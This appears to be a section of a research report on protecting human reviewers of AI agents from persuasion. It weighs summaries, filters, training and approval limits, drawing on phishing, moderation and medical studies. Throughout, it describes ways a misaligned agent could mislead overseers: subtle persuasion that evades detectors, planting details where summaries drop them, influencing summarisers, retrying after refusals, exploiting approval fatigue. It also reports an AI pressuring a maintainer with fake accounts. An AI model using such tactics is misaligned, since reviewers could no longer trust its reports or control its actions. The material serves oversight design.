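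#### What gets lost in rewriting

A language model that rewrites a text can change its meaning without anyone asking it to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using comments from a human expert. The students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them using the same comments. The models' edits shifted the meaning much further than the students' own revisions did, and all in a similar direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

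One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, a Claude Haiku model changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed its meaning, but kept the conclusion. It also dropped the student's "perhaps". In a summary of a code change, a similar reversal could turn "tests don't cover the permission check" into a claim that they do.

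The edits also roughly doubled emotional language, both positive and negative. Abdulhai and colleagues hadn't asked for a neutral tone, and asking for one might prevent this. But an employer shouldn't assume that passing text through a second model will make it more neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured distance in meaning, but not how often a rewrite is wrong. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) offer a rough figure in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* While building a set of test texts, they had language models condense short persuasive passages into plain factual statements. Two people checked 200 of the results and agreed that about 91% were faithful. Most of the errors were small. In one type, a demand such as "Introduce the law!" became a prediction that the law would be introduced.

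If the same rate held for agents' reports, about 90 summaries in 1,000 would contain a mistake. The real rate could well be higher, because the passages averaged only 72 words and a report on 900 lines of code has more details to lose. The most important figure for monitoring is how often a summary drops the one detail that should have changed the reader's decision, and none of these studies measured it.

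People may also take their opinions from the summary itself. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) looked at summaries that stressed either the harms or the benefits of a health topic, and its title gives the main result. Whoever chooses what a summary stresses therefore has some influence over the reader, even when the summary is short.

### Filters and subtle persuasion

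A filter blocks or deletes text that a classifier flags as manipulative, whereas a warden only comments on it. A reviewer can check a warden's warning against the text, but a filter's mistakes are harder to correct because she never sees what it removed.

Modzelewski and colleagues tested how well four language models detect persuasion. They had models rewrite persuasive human-written texts in several ways, for instance to make the persuasion stronger, or subtler and harder to detect. Annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that nearly all were still persuasive and followed the instructions. The detectors scored about 5% higher when the persuasion was stronger and about 20% lower when it was subtler. The pattern was the same in five other languages.

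The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive) with recall (the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for English news articles, with the last column calculated from the two scores. The non-persuasive texts seem to have been the same in both tests, so the false alarms should be the same too, and any fall in the score must come from persuasive texts that the detector missed.

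| Detector | F1, human-written | F1, subtle rewrite | Persuasive texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 57% fewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 50% fewer |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 22% fewer |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 20% fewer |

Gemma and Gemini seem to have done quite well, but F1 is a generous measure here. Half of the texts were persuasive, so a filter that flagged every text would have 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.67. All the English scores for subtle persuasion were below 0.67. Gemma and Gemini may have done well mainly because they flag many texts, whether persuasive or not, which would make them useless as filters.

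These detectors are no longer among the strongest models, and newer models may be better at both detecting and hiding persuasion. The test was also easy for the detectors because the rewriting models made only one attempt and got no feedback. An adaptive persuader could learn from seeing which of its reports got through.

Simple paraphrasing lowered the scores by less than 1%, so changing the wording alone doesn't necessarily remove the signs of persuasion. This result doesn't show what a neutral paraphrase would do, because the models were told to preserve the persuasion.

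The subtle rewrites used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements than the human originals did. A reviewer who has learned to distrust exclamation marks and superlatives could easily mistake this style for honest caution.

Another kind of filter uses the activity inside the model instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried one that almost perfectly identified bad code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs. Nobody had planted those errors, so there may have been no hidden intention to detect.

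A filter for persuasion could flag an honest argument for a good change while letting a plainly worded false statement through. No human trial seems to have tested whether people judge AI outputs better after a filter removes the persuasive parts.

### Who controls the summary or filter

When an agent summarises its own work, it controls what the reviewer reads, and the only real limit on that control is a cap on the summary's length. Having a second model write the summary reduces the agent's control, but the second model has to read the agent's text, which can influence it.

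*The Facade of Truth* (2026) studied how deceptive evidence affects language models' judgements. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's score fell from 0.95 to 0.39 in the first round and to 0.25 in the fifth. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 0.85 to 0.18. Both lost about three-quarters of their score, so GPT-5's greater capability seems to have given it little protection. The study didn't test summaries, but a summariser misled by a false claim will probably repeat it.

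The reviewer could then be worse off than with no defence, because she would read the agent's false claim calmly reworded by a system her employer trusts, without the original phrasing that might have made her suspicious. A filter that the agent has misled could do similar damage by deleting another system's honest objection as manipulative.

Ordinary software is much harder to manipulate with persuasive text. A version-control system lists the files that changed and a test server lists the tests that failed, whatever the agent's report says. The agent can still influence these results through the code it writes. A team could show the reviewer mainly this information and add a second model's summary only where she needs an explanation.

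The second model, like a warden, would have to read the code itself to notice the six lines. The agent could still try to influence the model through comments and variable names in the code.

Whatever system writes the summaries, somebody should compare a random sample with the originals. If 9% of summaries contain a mistake, a sample of 50 will include four or five faulty ones on average. The person checking them has to read the agent's unfiltered text, so she shouldn't also approve the agent's changes.

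Levy and colleagues describe a design that could fill much of the gap in the evidence. People answer a question too hard to answer unaided, with help from either an honest AI arguing for the right answer or a misaligned AI arguing for the wrong one. The misaligned AI can be more or less aggressive, since a more aggressive one may have more influence but is easier to catch. To test limits on what people see, experimenters would add several displays to this design, such as the full report, a neutral summary, five claims, or the code and test results alone.

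Such a trial would need nearly 400 judgements of bad changes per display to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that reviewers approve. If each reviewer judged ten bad changes, it would need at least forty reviewers per display. Half of the misaligned agents should also know which display the reviewer will see, so that they can write for the summariser or move their argument into the code comments.

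## Evidence from workplaces

Employers were choosing between training employees and filtering what they read long before AI agents wrote code. Training has done little in the best-studied case, phishing, where trained employees in the largest trials clicked on simulated phishing emails almost as often as untrained employees did. Content moderators, doctors and consultants face other parts of the monitor's problem, such as reading false claims all day or judging advice from a machine that is usually right.

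### Phishing training in a hospital system

A phishing email impersonates someone the reader trusts to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Phishers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so they are the closest workplace match for an adaptive persuader.

Many employers train their staff by sending them harmless fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the warning signs. Like prebunking, this training combines a weakened attack with a refutation, but people see the refutation only after they have fallen for the attack.

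Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The hospital system divided the employees at random into five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month, from a set of ten. People in one group saw only an error page if they clicked the link in the email. The other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, as a static page or an interactive exercise.

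Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email affected click rates far more, as these six examples show. The figures for trained employees are averages of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Untrained who clicked | Trained who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
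| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

After adjusting for the email and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimate that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%. That is an effect size of about d = 0.06, compared with 0.36 for belief in misinformation in the meta-analysis of prebunking trials.

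The effect was small partly because many employees got no training. Only employees who clicked saw a training page, and about 10% clicked in the first month. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Those who reached a training page mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions.

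People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one but not finished it. This might just be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive exercises took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them may have been unusually careful.

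The hospital system also requires an annual security course, but people who had taken it recently showed no sign of clicking less than people who had taken it almost a year before. An employer of code reviewers could easily make the same mistake of counting completed courses instead of measuring what reviewers do afterwards.

### Training everyone before the attack

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested employees after compulsory training, which avoided the problem of untrained employees. At an American financial technology company, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, while another 6,026 did the same and also practised on sample emails. A control group of 462 received no training until the trial ended. Everyone was sent one fake email within three months of the training.

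Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%. The practice exercises made no clear difference. Training also didn't significantly increase the reporting rate, which was 9.7% among trained employees and 8.9% among untrained employees.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests because the control group was so small. The 95% interval for the training's effect on the click rate runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of 3.5, so the training could have helped as much as it did in San Diego. The trial does rule out a large average benefit.

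The study also leaves open whether training helps against the most convincing attacks. The company's security staff had graded the emails by how many visible flaws they had and how well they fitted employees' normal work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. The effect of training was 9 to 10 percentage points more favorable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call this interaction non-significant, but its p-value was 0.014. But at most about 170 untrained people received a hard email, and part of the contrast arose because trained people clicked more than untrained people on easy emails, which is hard to explain except as chance.

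In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the usual training page could make people more likely to fall for phishing. A later experiment from the same research group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, trained people did no better than people who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Some of the apparent lack of skill may be a lack of effort, as with the people who were paid to judge headlines correctly.

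Training pages might also teach people that clicking isn't dangerous, because their mistake did no harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 fake-email campaigns at an American university with 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The upper figure would account for most of the gap, so their conclusion is safe only towards the lower end of that range.

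The extra clicking largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email. It increased slightly when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. The comparison between pages was not randomised, but an employer who plants bad changes in the review queue could still apply the idea. A reviewer who approves one should be told which sentence misled her and also what to do next time, such as opening the permission files.

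### Knowing the signs and using them

Training looks much more effective when researchers test what people can do than when they measure what people do at work. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a German state surveying office that sent all its staff to a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Volunteers then tried to tell ten phishing emails from ten genuine ones in screenshots. Most of the phishing emails looked plausible unless the reader checked the address behind the link.

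Average d-prime rose from 1.11 before the tutorial to 2.13 right after it, and the share of phishing emails that people recognised rose from 62% to 80%. Response bias didn't change significantly, so the improvement was in discernment, with an effect size of about 0.9. Separate groups took the test at each point, so practice on an earlier test didn't raise anyone's score. After four months, d-prime was still 1.60. This implies that the gain had a half-life of nearly four months, far longer than the eight days for the written lesson in the prebunking trials, but the estimate is rough because the later groups had about 35 people each.

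After six months, the office's staff no longer did significantly better than before the tutorial. Reinheimer and colleagues take this to mean the effect had worn off by then, but the groups were too small to detect a remaining gain of 0.4 or less.

At that point, other groups got a short reminder. People who watched a video scored 1.80 and people who worked through interactive examples scored 1.73. Six months later, both groups were still well above the original level (1.77 and 1.96), but only 17 and 12 people took those final tests. The interactive examples also shifted response bias, apparently towards suspicion, while the video had no significant effect on it. This is some evidence that monitoring teams given a few hours of good teaching could go longer between refreshers than the prebunking trials suggest.

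A tutorial doubled d-prime in Germany, while training hardly changed behaviour in San Diego, partly because the German teaching was longer and live. The tests also differed. The German volunteers knew that some of the emails were phishing, and finding them was their only task. The hospital's employees were answering messages between other tasks, and an email about their vacation policy gave them no reason to think of security, so they may have had the skill without using it.

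A code reviewer is somewhere between the two. Checking is her job, so she is more alert than a nurse reading email. But she mostly checks whether the code works, and she may not be looking for persuasion in the agent's report, just as the nurse isn't looking for fraud.

### What mail filters stop

According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health also filters its mail, blocking half of the roughly 30 million emails it receives each month. Even if the filter were 99.9% successful, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through. If each reached one employee, and training made employees 1.7 percentage points less likely to click, it would prevent about 255 clicks a month.

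A small drop in the filter's success rate would matter more than the training. If it fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, another 15,000 emails would get through. At a click rate of 12%, roughly the average for trained employees in the trial, employees would click on 1,800 of them, seven times as many clicks as the training prevents. The real ratio is probably lower, because much of what the filter blocks is ordinary spam that would fool fewer people.

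Filter makers report even higher success rates. Microsoft says its filter misses 0.003% of malicious emails and wrongly blocks 0.001% of clean ones (Redmondmag, 2025). These are the company's own figures, and it can count only the misses it later discovers. Microsoft (2026) also found that adding another company's filter to its own improved the detection of malicious email by an average of only 0.13%. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that result, but the result is plausible because two filters that look for the same signs would probably miss many of the same emails.

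Some attacks get past every filter. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied five companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. The companies' filters remove 17% of these, and employees report about 14,000 of the rest each month as suspicious. Over ten months, the researchers collected 1,551 reported emails that analysts had confirmed as malicious, or roughly one for every 90 reports. Nobody knows how many malicious emails employees received but didn't report.

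The attackers had planned around the filters:

- Filters distrust new websites, so attackers registered theirs weeks in advance.
- Filters open links to see where they lead, so some phishing sites showed a harmless page to anything that looked like a security scanner.
- Filters protect company computers, so attackers put links in QR codes, which people open on their own phones.

Rewording can also help attackers. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which common filters, including Gmail's, detected far fewer phishing emails after a language model rephrased them.

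Even so, filters do more than training to keep phishing away from people. Much of their advantage comes from evidence outside the message's wording. They check whether the sender's server is authorised to send mail for that address, compare links with lists of known dangerous sites, scan attachments and detect when thousands of people receive the same message. But an agent's report on the login change does come from the agent, may contain no links and goes to one reviewer. A filter for such reports would have to judge the argument itself, which proved difficult in experiments with persuasion detectors. Software that inspects the code is a better equivalent of a mail filter, because it doesn't need to decide whether the report is manipulative.

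Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 17 of the fake emails drew both clicks and reports, and employees reported nine of those before anyone clicked. Lain and colleagues found that a large company can use such reports to detect new campaigns quickly, at an acceptable cost. Similarly, if many copies of an agent use the same trick, the first reviewer to notice could warn the others. Such warnings would help less against an agent that varies its approach, just as employee reports help less against the small, carefully prepared attacks that Boulila and colleagues found.

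Ho and colleagues suggest putting money into measures that still work after a click, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These don't require the employee to detect anything.

### Moderators who read false claims all day

Phishing training is designed around the danger of a single bad decision. Content moderators, who decide what may stay on social media, risk gradually coming to believe false claims they see repeatedly. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

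*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The increase was similar for true and false headlines, so repetition did not clearly make moderators worse at telling them apart.

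A shift of 3 points after one repetition is small, but moderators may see the same claim hundreds of times. Lin and colleagues cite reports in The Verge, a technology news site, of former moderators who came to doubt that parts of the Holocaust happened or stopped believing that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were terrorism. Such cases can't show how common the problem is, or whether reading the material caused it.

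In a second trial, with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy rather than interest when they first saw them. This removed the effect of repetition on belief in false headlines. Rating accuracy took no training, and moderators didn't need to know whether a headline was true.

General warnings seem to be less useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference in the effect between experiments that warned people some statements might be false and experiments that didn't. Marking particular statements as true or false changed the effect. This fits the trials of AI-written articles, where a specific correction had a clearer effect than a general warning about AI.

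A reviewer may read "no security impact" in two hundred reports, often while distracted. On this evidence, the phrase could seem a little truer each time, whether or not anyone intended that. To counter this, her review form could ask her to mark each claim as true, false or unchecked on first reading. Lin and colleagues tested their question only within a single session, so the marking might lose its effect once she ticks the boxes out of habit.

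### When the machine is usually right

Unlike moderators, operators of automated systems read output that is nearly always correct. They may stop checking it, and then follow the system when it fails. Telling operators that the system can fail is like an advance warning, while letting them experience a failure in training is closer to prebunking.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a system that diagnosed faults. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the system's advice than people who had only been told that it could be wrong. The experiment was too small to establish whether they also accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. But unlike the prebunking trials, it directly measured checking, which is what a reviewer most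 needs to keep doing.

Professional expertise doesn't replace that kind of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly with a right suggestion | Graded correctly with a wrong suggestion |
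|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

The same happens outside radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice significantly reduced accuracy compared with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

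Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from an AI. Those whose advice was always right scored about 85%, while those who got wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73%. If the wrong advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by more than 20 percentage points.

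After 20 hours of training, several times what most employers would give their reviewers, doctors in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice from a system that didn't argue for it. The training may have helped, but every doctor received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Consultants who pushed back

A monitor who doubts an answer might reasonably ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

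Consultants were supposed to check GPT-4's answers by questioning them, but this gave the model more chances to persuade them. When they first questioned an answer, GPT-4 produced more statistics and supporting detail for it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, praise for their judgement and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it combined these approaches, with claims about its own credibility, more arguments and references to what "we" had found.

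An honest adviser should also offer more evidence when asked, so the first of these responses isn't manipulation by itself. The logs record how GPT-4 reacted, but they don't establish that its reactions changed the consultants' decisions. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and newer ones may concede more readily or argue better.

The researchers recommend training people to recognise the tactics, asking the model for neutral answers, checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI system to criticise the first. Checking outside the chat has the best support because it doesn't depend on anyone's resistance to persuasion. A reviewer who doubts that permissions are unaffected should therefore open the permission files before asking the agent about them. Asking for neutral answers is riskier, since a calm style can make people rely on an AI more.

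A monitor may not always know when she is dealing with the AI agent. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

### How these jobs differ from monitoring

An employee who suspects an email can usually delete it without losing anything. A reviewer has to decide about every change, and rejecting a good one wastes work that her employer wanted. The phishing trials counted only clicks on fake attacks and reports of them, so they didn't measure how many genuine emails the training led people to ignore. But the reviewer knows that an AI wrote the report, while phishing depends on deceiving the reader about who sent the email.

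Phishers also learn less from failure than an agent might. When nobody clicks, a phisher can't tell whether the filter blocked the email or the employee recognized it as phishing. A reviewer who rejects an agent's change normally explains why, and the agent uses her comments to write the next version. The trials used fake emails built from fixed templates, so even this closest comparison didn't test training against an attacker who read the trainee's replies.

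Moderators read claims that are aimed at the public. Someone who posts a conspiracy theory, for example, at most tries to slip it past the moderator, whereas an untrusted agent writes its report mainly for the reviewer. Moderators therefore probably face weaker persuasion than reviewers do, but much more repetition.

The wrong advice in the medical experiments was a planted error, not part of a strategy. An adversarial agent could be harder to catch, because it could choose to deceive only where checking is hardest. But the reviewer can run the code or read the six lines that skip the permission check, and then the agent's report matters much less. A radiologist has only the image to go on and often can't find out the right answer that day.

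The consultants could not settle their question this way, because no file shows which clothing brand will do best. Their experience is a better guide to monitoring an AI's strategic advice or research plans than to monitoring its code. It is also the only one of these settings in which the machine responded when people questioned it, although GPT-4 had no known aim beyond the task.

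## Which defence fits which oversight task

Prebunking and exposure limits suit different oversight tasks. A monitor who talks with an AI system mostly needs prebunking, because a limit strict enough to stop persuasion would also stop useful conversation. Someone who reads records of finished work can rely more on limits, because they can ignore most of the system's prose. Rare, high-stakes approvals justify the effort of using both defences. Raters whose scores train a model should rely mainly on limits, because the model can learn during training to avoid the tricks that prebunking taught the raters to recognise.

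No team has compared the two defences across these tasks, so the recommendations are inferences from how the tasks differ.

| Task | Attempts the system gets | Does it learn from rejection? | Detail the monitor needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | One per message | Yes, from every reply | Answers to her questions | An extra question, or good advice ignored |
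| Reading records afterwards | One per record | Only if someone passes on her findings | The actions, in order | Time spent investigating |
| Approving a rare high-stakes action | Few, unless it can resubmit | Yes, if she explains her refusal | The action's exact effect | One delay |
| Rating outputs for training | Thousands | Yes, through training | Independent evidence about the answer | Training discourages a good answer |

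### Live conversation

In a conversation, the system can change its approach after reading the monitor's reply. In Wachowiak and colleagues' trial, live warnings cut the adversary's success rate from about 65% to 30%, but each person had only one conversation about each decision. At work, a system might get several chances to influence the same decision.

As an illustration, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

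1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system has five independent attempts to mislead a monitor, cutting each attempt's chance of success (p) from 0.65 to 0.30 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from over 99% to about 83%. To keep that overall chance at 30%, a defence would have to cut p to about 0.07.

The result is much better if monitors report failed attempts and someone then stops the system. Let q be the share of failed attempts that they report. The system gets another try only when an attempt fails and nobody reports it, which has probability s = (1 − p)(1 − q). The total chance of success is then p(1 − sⁿ) ÷ (1 − s). For five attempts:

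| Failed attempts reported | Total success at p = 0.65 | Total success at p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 73% |
| Half | 79% | 46% |
| All | 65% | 30% |

In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, briefed participants flagged only about one manipulative message in ten, so the second row is probably the most realistic for a monitor without software to help her. If she reported half of the attempts she resisted, the total at p = 0.30 would fall from 73% to 46%. A report button beside the chat might therefore help as much as another lesson.

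Real attempts aren't independent. If the same three people in ten always gave in and the other seven never did, a system that kept trying one person would still succeed only 30% of the time. A system that can approach a new person after each refusal gets closer to the 83%, so an employer should send repeated requests back to whoever refused the first one. But a system that learns from refusals could do better than the formula predicts.

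Agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), so refusing isn't enough to make them give up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits these retries in its "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it stops the agent and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This limit suits an agent that makes honest mistakes but is lenient for one that is trying to deceive. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 66% of the time. An employer could allow several rejections for ordinary bugs but stop the agent after its first materially false statement.

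Exposure limits have a serious drawback in conversation because they stop the monitor from asking follow-up questions. Hiding facts about the monitor from the AI doesn't have this drawback, but it seems to bring little benefit. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some adversaries the participant's personality scores and answers about programming and investing. This made no clear difference, although the trial may have been too small to detect one.

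A monitor who talks with the AI should have a short briefing before she starts, live warnings during the conversation, and a way to check facts outside the chat. False alarms do little harm if she responds by asking for evidence, but they do more if she rejects good advice.

### Reading records afterwards

A security analyst who reviews on Monday what an agent did over the weekend has an easier job in one respect, because the agent can't respond to her. It also learns nothing from her suspicions unless someone passes them on or uses them in training. Her main difficulty is volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can produce more than people can review, and that scrutiny can weaken long before a failure reveals it.

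An exposure limit fits this task well. It saves the analyst's attention, and she can still open the full record when something looks odd. Anthropic's auto mode is a working example, although its reader is a model. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's file reads and web searches, which may contain hostile instructions.

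Anthropic tested other versions of the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The checker did worse when it also saw the explanations and results. It missed the fewest cases when it saw only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A display for human analysts could likewise show the original request and the actions, and show the agent's explanations only when the analyst clicks for them.

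This limit loses information. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The final version still missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had given permission, a judgement it still has to make when the agent's arguments are removed.

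The display also has to show the actions in order, because steps that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, just as two safe half-answers from an oracle can combine into an unsafe answer. An analyst who reads a random sample of single actions would miss this danger.

### How much detail can a summary afford to lose?

A team with too many records to read in full may want summaries instead. Whether summaries protect monitors better than prebunking depends on how often they leave out a detail that would have changed a monitor's judgement.

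Suppose that a misleading record wins approval 65% of the time without any defence, the rate for Wachowiak and colleagues' adversary. Suppose also that prebunking cuts this rate by 48%, the reduction Orchinik and Rand found for advance warnings about political persuasion. For a summary, we assume a cut of 80%, because nobody has measured the real figure. But in a share L of cases, the summary leaves out the decisive detail and the monitor always approves.

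Prebunking leaves a success rate of 0.65 × 0.52, or 33.8%. The summary leaves 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%, when the detail survives and 100% when it doesn't. The summary is better if

L + (1 − L) × 0.13 < 0.338

which means that L has to be below about 24%. More generally, if prebunking cuts success by b and the summary cuts it by c, the limit is

L = p(c − b) ÷ (1 − p(1 − c))

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures for how quickly the effect fades come from Maertens and colleagues' text lesson, which kept 38% of its initial effect after 29 days, or 64% when people had read it a second time.

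| Assumption changed | The summary wins if L is below |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Misleading records succeed 30% of the time, not 65% | 10% |
| Misleading records succeed 90% of the time | 35% |
| Prebunking cuts success by 59.5%, the top of the 95% interval | 15% |
| Prebunking cuts success by 36.8%, the bottom of the interval | 32% |
| Prebunking cuts success by 24%, the more cautious reading of the same trials | 42% |
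| Prebunking has faded to 38% of its first effect | 46% |
| Prebunking has faded to 64%, with a booster | 37% |
| The summary cuts success by 60%, not 80% | 11% |
| The summary cuts success by 48% or less | No value of L |

The choice between summaries and prebunking depends most on how much persuasion the summary removes. If it removes no more than prebunking does, it can't be the better defence, even if it keeps every detail. That could easily happen if the persuasion lies in the facts the agent selected. The second most important factor is the time since training. A team that trained its monitors a month ago and gave them no refresher could tolerate nearly twice as much lost detail as one that trained them this morning.

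The best available hint about L is the 9% of machine-condensed passages that at least one of two human checkers did not accept as faithful. This is well below 24%, but nobody was trying to cause those errors. An agent that learns how the summariser works can put the decisive detail where summaries tend to drop it. If the summariser reads only the agent's report, and the report omits the six lines in the login change, L for that change is 100%.

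The formula applies to someone who reads only the summary. A reviewer who also has the code can still find the six lines. The formula also leaves out false alarms on honest records and the reading time a summary saves.

### Approving a rare high-stakes action

Approvals are a good safeguard only if people look at what they approve. Developers who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests so the agent can continue working.

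Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

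Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and testers who aren't working on their own projects have less reason to be careful. Some of the decline may also reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 requests. But data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, yet reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People seem to engage more with occasional decisions about the whole job than with frequent small ones.

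Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who judged every action spent roughly eight seconds on each. They approved 40% of those seven and refused about 6% of the actions the job required, which gives a d-prime of about 1.8. When a model handled the routine actions and people saw only ten requests, they approved 46% of the seven. So cutting the number of requests doesn't by itself make people careful, at least within a session of a few minutes.

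A third group set rules beforehand for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions the system asked them about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision, which gives the agent another chance to persuade the person. For the login change, "nobody may skip a permission check without a second reviewer" is a better rule than "ask me".

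An adversary could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the first kind. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. An attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, and never when it sent 26%. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they also performed poorly at the start, unlike the simulated reviewer.

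Keeping approvals rare makes both defences more practical. The reviewer can take a two-minute refresher just before each one, so the lesson has little time to fade. Her employer can also have its own tools work out what each action would do, which approval requests sometimes leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative requests in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. One request showed only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

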